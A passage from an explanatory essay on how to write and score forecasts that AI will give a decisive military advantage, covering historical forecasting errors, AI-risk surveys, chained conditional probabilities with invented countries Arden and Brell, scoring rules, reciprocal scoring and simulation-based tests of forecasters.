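Friedman's officials answered 30 to 40 survey questions in one sitting, while the Canadian analysts wrote about their own regions and had their drafts reviewed by managers and colleagues. That probably explains much of the difference, though nobody has tested both groups on the same questions. The officials were good at telling likelier statements from less likely ones, but their overconfidence cancelled out the benefit.

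The officials' overconfidence was partly correctable. Friedman gave a random subset of them two minutes of reading about how overconfident earlier groups had been, and that subset averaged a score of 0.274, against 0.291 for the rest (lower is better).

Friedman also found that people tend to assign too high a probability to whatever a question suggests. He asked half of a group for the chance that Boko Haram had killed more civilians than ISIS since 2010, and the other half for the chance that ISIS had killed more. The two average probabilities should add up to 100 percent, but over 280 such questions they added up to 110. A survey that asks for the chance that AI will bring a decisive advantage will therefore tend to produce a higher estimate of that chance than one that asks for the chance that it won't.

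### Two wars that surprised the forecasters

Before the 1991 Gulf War, Joshua Epstein of the Brookings Institution forecast that about 1,000 to 4,000 Americans would die. About 150 died in battle, so even his lower figure was nearly seven times the actual number. Forecasters generally overestimated American deaths, probably in part because they thought the Iraqi army was larger than it was. They also had little reason to expect so many Iraqi soldiers to desert.

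In February 2022, US officials made the opposite mistake and underestimated Ukraine's resistance. General Mark Milley, the chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, reportedly told members of Congress in private that Kyiv could fall within 72 hours of a full Russian invasion. Russian forces never took the city and withdrew from its outskirts about five weeks after invading. Lieutenant General Scott Berrier, the head of the Defense Intelligence Agency, told senators that March that he had questioned the Ukrainians' will to fight and had been wrong. US intelligence agencies had, however, correctly predicted Russia's political decision to invade.

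| | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| American battle deaths, 1991 | About 1,000 to 4,000 | About 150 |
| Fall of Kyiv, 2022 | Possibly within 72 hours | Did not fall |

Forecasters overestimated the Iraqi army and underestimated the Ukrainian one. Most knew roughly what equipment each side had but misjudged how well the defenders would fight. Stephen Biddle's simulations of the Battle of 73 Easting suggest that how well the defenders fight can affect the result as much as technology does. A forecast of AI advantage that compares only the two sides' software also leaves out this factor.

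Milley's warning also can't be scored, because it gave no probability. Vague wording has contributed to deadly decisions. In 1961, the American military staff reviewing the plan to land Cuban exiles at the Bay of Pigs estimated that it had about a 30 percent chance of success. The Joint Chiefs told President Kennedy in writing only that it had a "fair chance". He took this as encouragement, and the landing failed.

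These two wars are famous because the forecasts were so wrong, which means they cannot show how often such forecasts fail. Measuring that would require a complete list of forecasts made before many wars, with probabilities attached. Friedman explains that such a record is hard to get because important events in national security are rare, practitioners seldom state explicit probabilities, and the most important judgments are often secret.

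### Current forecasts about AI and war

Some forecasters now state probabilities. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) presents a survey from May and June 2026 of AI experts, the public and "superforecasters", people who did unusually well in earlier forecasting contests. The question closest to war was whether an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050. The median expert gave a probability of 62 percent, the median superforecaster 70 percent and the median member of the public 35 percent.

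Experts and superforecasters also thought that such an event, if it happened, had a 50 percent chance of happening by 2035. Multiplying the medians gives a rough probability of 31 to 35 percent that it happens by then. They most often expected the cause to be errors in critical infrastructure or a cyberattack, followed by autonomous or AI-assisted military systems.

The strike on the school in Minab killed well over 50 people, but whether the judges would count it as "AI-driven" depends on how strictly they read the term.

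The institute has already had to rule on one borderline case. Its panel gave a 50 percent chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Days after the survey closed, the American government suspended foreigners' access to two Anthropic models. The institute ruled that this did not count as restricting a first release, because Anthropic had already released both models.

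Other surveys are harder to use. For the Atlantic Council's *Global Foresight 2036* (2026), nearly 450 experts described the world they expected in ten years, and their scenarios included AI that matches or surpasses human abilities and a war over Taiwan. In the previous edition, *Welcome to 2035*, 45 percent of respondents expected a war fought at least partly in space within a decade. That share can't be read as a 45 percent probability, because if every respondent thought such a war was 55 percent likely, the share would be 100 percent.

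The institute's published highlights don't cover which side AI would help to win, or by how much. The panel forecast harm, and a weapon can do great harm without giving anyone an advantage.

### Which parts of a forecast have a record

A forecast that AI will decide a war has several parts, and the evidence is much stronger for some than for others. Forecasts that a technology will exist by a given date have been fairly accurate, especially for information technology.

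Whether armed forces will widely use a technology once it works is much less certain. Kott and Perconti deliberately left adoption out of their assessment because armies often wait for a war before they buy. O'Hanlon did consider what forces had deployed, but he is one forecaster grading his own forecasts. Laser communication would probably pass Kott and Perconti's test because working systems exist, but O'Hanlon lowered his grade for it because troops on the move still hardly used it.

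Analysts can accurately forecast some political events several months ahead, including whether a government will start a war. Nobody knows how often forecasts of how the fighting will go are right, and the best-known examples were badly wrong in both directions.

None of these studies scored a forecast that a technology would decide a war, which would require judging how the war would have gone without the technology. The existing record can therefore only set an upper limit on the chance that such a forecast comes true. If sufficiently powerful AI has an 87 percent chance of arriving on time, the chance that it arrives on time and then decides a war is at most 87 percent.

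## How to score forecasts of AI military advantage

Nobody can score the forecast that AI will be decisive in the next war, because it doesn't specify who is fighting, by what date, or what would count as decisive. Forecasters can fix most of this by rewriting the claim as a set of specific questions before anyone gives a probability. Anyone will be able to look up the answers to some of these questions. Others depend on how the war would have gone without AI. Nobody can observe that, so researchers have tried several substitutes for a direct answer.

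### Writing the questions

Some years after the missile war between the invented countries Arden and Brell, Arden has software that finds and ranks targets. One of its ministers announces that AI will be decisive if the two countries fight again. The table shows what a question writer has to specify.

| Part of the claim | What the question must fix | Example |
|---|---|---|
| "AI" | Which system, and how much use | Arden's targeting software, used to choose at least 1,000 targets |
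| The war | Parties, dates and size | Arden against Brell, beginning in 2031, with at least 1,000 battle deaths |
| "Decisive" | An outcome and a deadline | Arden holds the border province of Corvel 180 days after the first attack |
| Missing from the claim | Who rules, and on what evidence | A panel named before forecasting opens, using satellite images |

The question about Corvel is easy to check, but it is about victory and not about AI. Arden might take the province because Brell's soldiers desert, as many Iraqis did in 1991. AI's contribution needs separate questions, one for each meaning of "decisive":

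- **Necessary:** would Arden have failed to take Corvel without the software?
- **Earlier or cheaper:** would Arden have needed at least twice as long, or lost at least twice as many soldiers?

A question about whether the software was sufficient is hardly worth asking, since Arden will send its army as well.

Question writers should then invent a few ambiguous outcomes and ask two people to judge each one independently. For example, Arden might hold 95 percent of Corvel on day 180, or gain Corvel through a ceasefire. If the two people disagree, the question needs rewording. Such a test case could have settled in advance whether the suspension of two Anthropic models met the Forecasting Research Institute's criteria.

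It also helps to ask half the forecasters for the chance that Arden takes Corvel and the other half for the chance that it doesn't. In Friedman's study of military officials, the answers to pairs of questions like these added up to 110 percent.

Precise questions can be too small to matter. In a 2015 class published by Edge (2015), Tetlock said that forecasting tournaments had a way to keep score but were "at least two-thirds short" of a mechanism that could guide policy. A defense ministry has no need to know about Corvel on day 180 for its own sake. But several small questions can together address the large one if they follow the steps by which the claim is supposed to come true.

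### Splitting the forecast into links

A forecast that AI will win a war for Arden against Brell depends on at least four conditions: Arden must have better software, its forces must use it, Brell must fail to find a counter in time, and the advantage must be enough to achieve Arden's aim. Suppose an analyst in Arden gives these probabilities for a war in 2031.

| Link | Question | Probability |
|---|---|---|
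| A lead exists | Does Arden's software find at least twice as many hidden vehicles per hour as Brell's? | 0.8 |
| Forces use it | If so, do at least half of Arden's brigades have it when the war starts? | 0.6 |
| No counter in time | If they do, is its hit rate in the third month at least half what it was in the first? | 0.5 |
| The aim is met | If it is, does Arden hold Corvel after 180 days? | 0.4 |

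The chance that all four come true is

0.8 × 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.096,

or about 0.10. None of the four numbers is especially pessimistic, and an analyst who thought only about the software might well have stopped at 0.8.

This multiplication works only if each probability is conditional on the earlier links holding. Suppose Arden has a 0.6 chance of equipping its brigades if its software is ahead, but only 0.1 if it isn't. The overall chance that it equips them is 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.5. Multiplying 0.8 by this overall figure gives a 0.40 chance of a lead that reaches the troops, but the correct answer is 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48.

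The error can also make the forecast too high. Brell will work much harder on decoys and jamming once Arden's brigades have the software. The chance that Brell has no counter might therefore be 0.7 overall but 0.5 once Arden's brigades have the software, and using 0.7 would raise the final answer from 0.10 to 0.13. Even the 0.8 needs care, because if Arden is more likely to attack when it is ahead, the outbreak of war is evidence of a lead.

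A sceptic can also abuse this method by adding links. Ten links with a probability of 0.9 each multiply to 0.35, so almost any claim will look unlikely if someone divides it into enough links. Each link should be a point where the forecast could really fail and where a judge could tell whether it had. The product also covers only one route to victory. Arden might hold Corvel without any lead in AI, so the chance that it wins the war is higher than 0.10.

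Scoring the links separately shows where a forecaster went wrong. Suppose the minister gave 0.95 to the lead and 0.9 to each of the other links, for a combined probability of 0.69. War breaks out, and Arden has the better software and has fielded it in its brigades, but within three months Brell's decoys have cut the hit rate by two-thirds.

| Question | Outcome | Analyst's Brier score | Minister's Brier score |
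|---|---|---|---|
| A lead exists | 1 | 0.04 | 0.0025 |
| Forces use it | 1 | 0.16 | 0.01 |
| No counter in time | 0 | 0.25 | 0.81 |
| The aim is met | Not scored, as its condition failed | – | – |
| Whole chain | 0 | 0.01 | 0.48 |

The minister forecast Arden's technology more accurately but was much worse at forecasting Brell. The airmen of the 1930s made the same mistake, and a single score for the whole chain would have hidden it. Scoring each part of the claim separately also gives results sooner, because judges can rule on the software and the brigades before fighting starts.

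### Two forecasters and a disputed result

Suppose nobody had done this work, and two forecasters had simply answered "Will AI be decisive for Arden?", A with a probability of 0.8 and B with 0.3. In the war, Arden's aircraft destroy 85 percent of the targets on their list, but Brell keeps Corvel. This is roughly what happened to the United States in Iran in 2026. A was the better forecaster if "decisive" means destroying most of the targets, and B was if it means that Brell loses Corvel.

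| Test of "decisive" | Result | A (said 0.8) | B (said 0.3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arden met its war aims | 0 | 0.64 | 0.09 |
| Arden destroyed at least 80% of its targets | 1 | 0.04 | 0.49 |
| A panel gives a 0.4 chance that AI was decisive | 0.4 | 0.40 | 0.25 |

B's forecast scores much better than A's if we judge them on war aims, and much worse if we judge them on targets. An air force that hired A would have a strong incentive to judge on targets, and it could defend that choice by pointing out that the software's job was to find targets.

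The last row covers a panel that can't decide. If it thinks there is a 0.4 chance that the right answer is yes, then A's expected score is

0.4 × 0.04 + 0.6 × 0.64 = 0.40,

and B's is 0.4 × 0.49 + 0.6 × 0.09 = 0.25. B comes out ahead because 0.3 is closer than 0.8 to the panel's figure. The two would tie if the panel said 0.55, halfway between them.

The choice of panel therefore matters a great deal. If five judges say 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6, their average is 0.4. If two retired airmen who both say 0.8 replace the two most sceptical judges, the average rises to 0.62, which makes A the better forecaster.

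The remedy is to choose the test before collecting forecasts, or to collect a forecast for each test. A might have given 0.8 for the targets and 0.3 for the war aims, in which case A and B did not disagree about the war.

### Why pairs of conditional forecasts mislead

Forecasters can estimate the chance that Arden wins if it uses the AI software and the chance that it wins if it doesn't. The difference between these two conditional forecasts often doesn't measure the effect of the software.

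In *Reciprocal Scoring*, Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) use mask mandates to illustrate the problem. A forecaster who thinks a government will mandate masks only if an epidemic gets very bad will expect more deaths with a mandate than without one, even if they are quite sure that masks save lives.

Armies also turn to new weapons when they are in trouble. Suppose Arden is equally likely to face an easy war or a hard one, and uses its software in 20 percent of easy wars and 80 percent of hard ones.

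| Chance that Arden wins | Easy war | Hard war | Across the wars where Arden makes this choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the software | 0.95 | 0.40 | 0.51 |
| Without it | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.78 |

The software helps in both kinds of war. But an honest, perfectly informed forecaster would answer 0.51 for "if Arden uses it" and 0.78 for "if it doesn't", because Arden uses it mostly in hard wars. Judges could score both answers, and both would be right, but a minister who treated the difference between them as the software's effect would scrap a useful weapon.

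Karger and colleagues propose asking what would happen if someone imposed the policy immediately and everything else stayed the same. That is the right question, but nobody can score the comparison in the real world, because we only ever see what happens with the policy or without it.

### Worlds that can be rerun

IARPA, the agency that funds research for American intelligence, tried to get around this with a program called Forecasting Counterfactuals in Uncontrolled Settings (FOCUS). It planned to start the program in July 2018, according to Intelligence Community News' *IARPA posts draft FOCUS BAA*. IARPA wrote in *Forecasting Counterfactuals in Uncontrolled Settings (FOCUS)* that organizations base the lessons they learn from failures on claims about what would have worked instead, but it saw little evidence that these were usually the right lessons. Much the same is true of the lessons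 drawn from the bombing surveys.

Nobody can rerun history, so IARPA had hundreds of people make predictions about complex simulations. Barbara Mellers, a psychologist whose team competed, said in Luckbox's *The Superforecasters* that they considered questions such as what would have happened if Hitler had been born a girl. But the organizers could check answers only for the simulated games.

IARPA judged that its FOCUS program helped analysts answer "what if" questions correctly, but one team's results were more modest. *A Crowd of 'Crowds Within'* (Widmer, Summerville and colleagues, 2021) describes groups of three who were trained on one of five simulations and given 12 hours over six days to answer 18 counterfactual questions. The team tried ten ways of combining each group's answers. The best was to average each person's early and final estimates, which beat a plain average by only 0.0066.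 Giving more weight to members whose teammates had confidence in them made the answers slightly worse. The differences are tiny, but they suggest that a panel should not defer to its most impressive member.

The idea has since come back as a test for AI models. Lee, Merrill and colleagues (2026), in *ForecastBench-Sim*, used two computer games and a model of an epidemic, and their method has four steps:

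1. Run a simulated world up to some date and save it.
2. Write a report on its condition, which is all that the forecasters see.
3. Replay the world 1,000 times from the saved point, changing only the random numbers. If a city suffers a flood in 30 of the replays, the true probability of a flood is 0.03.
4. Score each forecast f against the true probability q as (f − q)².

The formula is the part of the expected Brier score that a forecaster can control. Under it, a correct forecast always scores zero, the best possible score, whereas in the real world a correct forecast can still score badly through bad luck. The researchers can also change one thing in the saved world, such as vaccinating half the population, and replay it with and without the change to answer a counterfactual question.

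Tests of 24 AI models found two weaknesses that matter for forecasts of war. In a city-building game, every model overestimated the probability of rare events, with average forecasts from 0.05 to 0.30 when the true average was 0.015. In a strategy game based on Civilization, the models revised their forecasts after learning a new fact. When the fact mattered, they moved in the right direction about nine times in ten, but by the wrong amount, and none did better than a simple rule that ignored the fact. Anyone who estimates a chain of conditional probabilities has to make this kind of revision at every step.

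These results come from models and may not hold for human experts. The models saw only a report, while the true probabilities came from the complete saved world, so some of their error was unavoidable. But on the epidemic questions without a vaccine, only 7 of the 24 models beat a textbook formula that used only the report, so some of the error was avoidable.

It is harder to tell whether skill in a simulated world carries over to a real one. Lee and colleagues found one error that did carry over, which was that the models underestimated how high outcomes could go. When the models gave a number that the outcome should have exceeded at most a quarter of the time, the outcome exceeded it 56 percent of the time at the longest range in the strategy game, and 82 percent of the time at 20 weeks in historical American measles records.

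An army could use this method to test its own experts. It could take a combat simulation like the one Stephen Biddle used for the battle of 73 Easting, replay each battle 1,000 times with AI targeting and 1,000 times without, and ask the experts to predict the difference in results. It could then give more weight to the most accurate experts when they judge a real war.

But the simulation would be worst at testing how the enemy responds, which is what forecasters of war have most often got wrong. In an earlier paper on *ForecastBench-Sim*, Lee, Merrill and Karger (2026) warned that their game's opponents follow fixed rules, and that skill against them may not transfer to worlds with adaptive, human-like adversaries.

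### Asking forecasters to predict each other

Reciprocal scoring works without a true answer. The organizers split good forecasters into separate teams and pay each person based on how close their forecast is to the other team's median. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15* explains that if everyone expects the others to aim for accuracy, the accurate answer is the natural one to converge on.

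In June 2021, Karger and colleagues tested the method on questions whose answers could be checked. They asked 1,284 people to forecast ten quantities a few weeks ahead, such as the price of oil and the temperature in New York. One group competed for prizes and was scored against the outcomes. Another competed to match the forecasts of a panel of superforecasters, and a control group knew that nobody would score them. The people who tried to match the panel were about as accurate as those scored against the outcomes, and clearly more accurate than the control group. On a second measure, which used each person's whole range of estimates, the people scored against the outcomes did slightly better.

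In an earlier study, from August 2020, they had asked two teams of a dozen proven forecasters to estimate how many Americans would die of COVID-19 that year, and how many would die under each of 13 policies. The policy estimates could not be checked against outcomes, but the teams, which did not communicate, ranked the policies very similarly, with a correlation of 0.83.

The teams could agree and still be wrong, because two teams that read the same news can make the same mistake. One of the questions, the number of deaths with no change in policy, could be checked. The forecasters' median was 280,000, and the actual number was just under 379,000. For 2021 they expected about 110,000 deaths, and there had been almost 317,000 by the end of September. Similarly, two panels of Air Staff officers in 1937 would both have predicted about 50 casualties per ton of bombs, and reciprocal scoring would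 have rated them highly despite the error.

Karger and colleagues listed four ways in which the method could go wrong, and each is a danger in military forecasting:

- **Shared bias.** Someone who expects the other team to be too optimistic earns more by being too optimistic as well.
- **Private information.** Someone who knows a fact that the other team doesn't should ignore it.
- **Laziness.** If everyone gives the same careless answer, everyone gets the prize.
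- **Collusion.** Friends on different teams can agree on an answer.

One proposed way to handle private information is to use large teams. If each of 50 people on the other team has an independent 10 percent chance of finding a fact, the chance that they all miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5 percent. This works for an obscure article in a foreign language, but it fails for military secrets, which governments work hard to hide.

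Seven of the 19 participants who completed an anonymous survey afterwards said they had sometimes reported something other than their exact belief, though by only about 15 percent on average.

The strongest criticism comes from Lehmann (2024), who reviewed more than 25 methods of this type in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*. He thought the evidence for them was too sparse and weak to recommend using them yet, partly because most are too complicated for participants to understand. In one experiment he describes, people playing a simple game soon learned to coordinate on false answers that paid better, and people paid a flat fee were more honest.

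Lehmann also pointed out that the test with 1,284 people did not quite test reciprocal scoring. Participants were predicting the forecasts of a panel of known experts, whom the organizers scored against the real outcomes. Those experts were trying to be right, so matching them is safer than matching people who are trying to match you. The objection is fair, and it suggests a better design for military questions. Organizers should mix in some questions with checkable answers, without telling the teams which ones they are, and exclude the teams that do badly on them.

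Comparing forecasters with each other may be more useful for choosing whom to trust. *Forecast Aggregation via Peer Prediction* (Wang, Liu and Chen, 2019) used such comparisons to give some people's forecasts more weight without knowing anyone's past record, which made the combined forecasts more accurate across 14 sets of human predictions. A ministry could do the same years before a war showed which forecasts were right.

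### Rules for the judges

A panel of experts who have studied a particular war is still the best available judge of whether AI was decisive in it. The panel would do the same job as the old bombing surveys, whose history suggests what to do differently.

The judges should be independent of the service that fought and of the companies that sold the software. Sponsor bias entered the earlier surveys mostly through the choice of questions, so fixing the questions before the war removes much of the opportunity for it. Judges should not rule on their own plans, as Solly Zuckerman did on the bombing of railways. The questioners should appoint the judges before the outcome is known, because afterwards each side will know which experts would help it.

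Panels that score forecasts need access to both sides' records. The attacker's logs can show what the software proposed and what officers changed. Only the defender's records can show what a strike destroyed and what the defender's leaders were thinking when they gave in or fought on. The American surveyors had German files in 1945, but those who studied the 1991 Gulf War had no Iraqi ones. Where the enemy's government survives, a panel may have to wait decades for its records, and should widen its range of estimates in the meantime.

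Each judge should write down a probability before the panel meets and another afterwards, and the panel should publish them all. Judges who start with a discussion tend to produce one agreed sentence, and the reader never learns how much the judges disagreed.

Finally, the panel should rule more than once. After one year, it can count wrecks, interview soldiers and read its own side's logs. After five years, it will have memoirs and perhaps a change of government. After 20 years, some secret files will be open. The evidence on Japan's surrender changed a good deal when the American government began to release intercepted Japanese messages in the 1970s. The scoring of Tetlock's 25-year forecasts, which *Prediction in international relations is hard sometimes* discusses, shows that waiting is practical.

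The table shows how the scores of forecasters A and B would change if a panel became steadily more sceptical.

| Ruling | Panel's probability that AI was decisive | A (said 0.8) | B (said 0.3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| After one year | 0.6 | 0.28 | 0.33 |
| After five years | 0.4 | 0.40 | 0.25 |
| After 20 years | 0.3 | 0.46 | 0.21 |

A is ahead at one year but behind after that. The panel should keep its old rulings published beside the new ones, because usually only the first ruling will be available when a ministry decides what to buy.

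All this is expensive, but a panel need not investigate every question. Lehmann notes that a proper scoring rule still rewards honesty if there is only a chance that anyone will apply it. A ministry could collect forecasts on 50 questions and announce that it will pick five at random for a full investigation. Forecasters would then have reason to answer all 50 honestly, as long as they don't know which five will be picked until they have answered.

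### Wars that never happen

Most forecasts about AI and war are conditional, and most of the conditions will never be met. If Arden and Brell stay at peace, the judges cancel every question about the fighting. The possibility of cancellation doesn't change which answer gets the best expected score, but it weakens the incentive to give that answer. A forecaster who believes a probability is 0.3 but announces 0.8 can expect a Brier score that is worse by 0.25 if the war happens. If the chance of war is only 5 percent, the expected penalty falls to 0.0125, which is unlikely to deter someone who wants a headline.

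Several things can help:

- Ask about many possible wars, so that at least a few of the conditions are met.
- Ask about smaller leads too. A question about a country that is two years ahead in AI may never come up, but one about a six-month lead probably will.
- Ask about exercises. An army can run the same exercise with and without the software, choosing at random which units get it.
- Count cancelled forecasts as unscored, and publish how many each forecaster has.

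Someone with 40 bold forecasts and 38 cancellations does not have a good record, however well the other two turned out.

Rare events need a different scoring rule, because the Brier score barely separates one small probability from another. An alternative is the logarithmic score, which penalizes a forecaster by −log₂ of the probability they gave to what happened. Suppose the true chance that a surprise attack disarms a nuclear power is 1 percent, and one forecaster says 0.1 percent while another says 2 percent. The table shows how much worse each can expect to score than someone who says 1 percent.

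| Forecast | Extra Brier score | Extra logarithmic penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% (ten times too low) | 0.000081 | 0.020 |
| 2% (twice too high) | 0.000100 | 0.0045 |

The forecaster who understated the danger tenfold does slightly better on the Brier score but more than four times worse on the logarithmic score. The logarithmic ranking is surely the right one for a question about nuclear war. But the logarithmic score gives an infinite penalty to anyone who forecasts 0 for an event that then happens, so organizers usually set a minimum forecast.

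Scoring forecasts only on the disasters that happened is also a mistake. After a surprise like the fall of a capital in three days, journalists look for the person who predicted it, and that is often someone who predicts disaster every year. Lee and colleagues avoid this problem, which statisticians call the forecaster's dilemma, by choosing questions about rare events before anyone knows the outcomes. Money also doesn't work well as a reward for forecasting catastrophes, since a forecaster can't spend a prize after one. Lehmann observes that forecasters who will be paid later therefore have a reason to say that the risk is zero.

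Finally, forecasts can change what happens. Suppose that in January an expert publishes a 0.6 chance that Arden will attack Brell within the year. Brell reads the forecast and signs an alliance, and Arden does not attack. The expert's Brier score is 0.36, which is worse than the 0.01 of a rival who said 0.1. If the forecast led to the alliance and so prevented the attack, the expert scores worse because the warning was useful. A forecast that Arden's AI will soon be unbeatable could also lead Brell to sabotage it, so that the lead never appears, or to attack first.

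A ministry can partly separate testing its forecasters from warning people. For a test, it can keep the forecasts secret until the deadline has passed, so that they influence nobody. A warning has to be published, so the ministry should ask for both the overall chance of an attack and the chance if Brell does nothing new in the next month. It should also record who read the forecast and what they did about it. If Brell does act, the conditional question lapses and the judges have to leave the warning unscored.

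Popper, Lempert and colleagues (2021), in *Forecasts and decisions*, object to the emphasis on accuracy. They argue that when uncertainty is very deep, forecasts should be judged by whether they lead to better decisions. They have a point, because two forecasts can have very different scores and still support the same decision. Suppose that Brell can spend $1 billion on decoys and shelters that would save it $10 billion if Arden's software works. The spending is worthwhile if the software has more than a 0.1 chance of working. Forecasters A and B put that chance at 0.8 and 0.3, so Brell should spend the money whichever forecast it uses.

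Their standard is hard to apply, though. To show that a forecast led to a better decision, someone has to work out what the government would have done without it and how that would have turned out, which is another counterfactual that nobody can check. Accuracy is easier to check, so a ministry should score forecasts on accuracy and use the decision it faces to choose which questions to ask. Brell mostly needs to know whether the probability is above or below 0.1. If Arden is thinking of attacking a country with nuclear weapons, it needs to know whether its chance of success is 0.9 or 0.999, and no forecaster has a long enough record to show that they can tell those apart.
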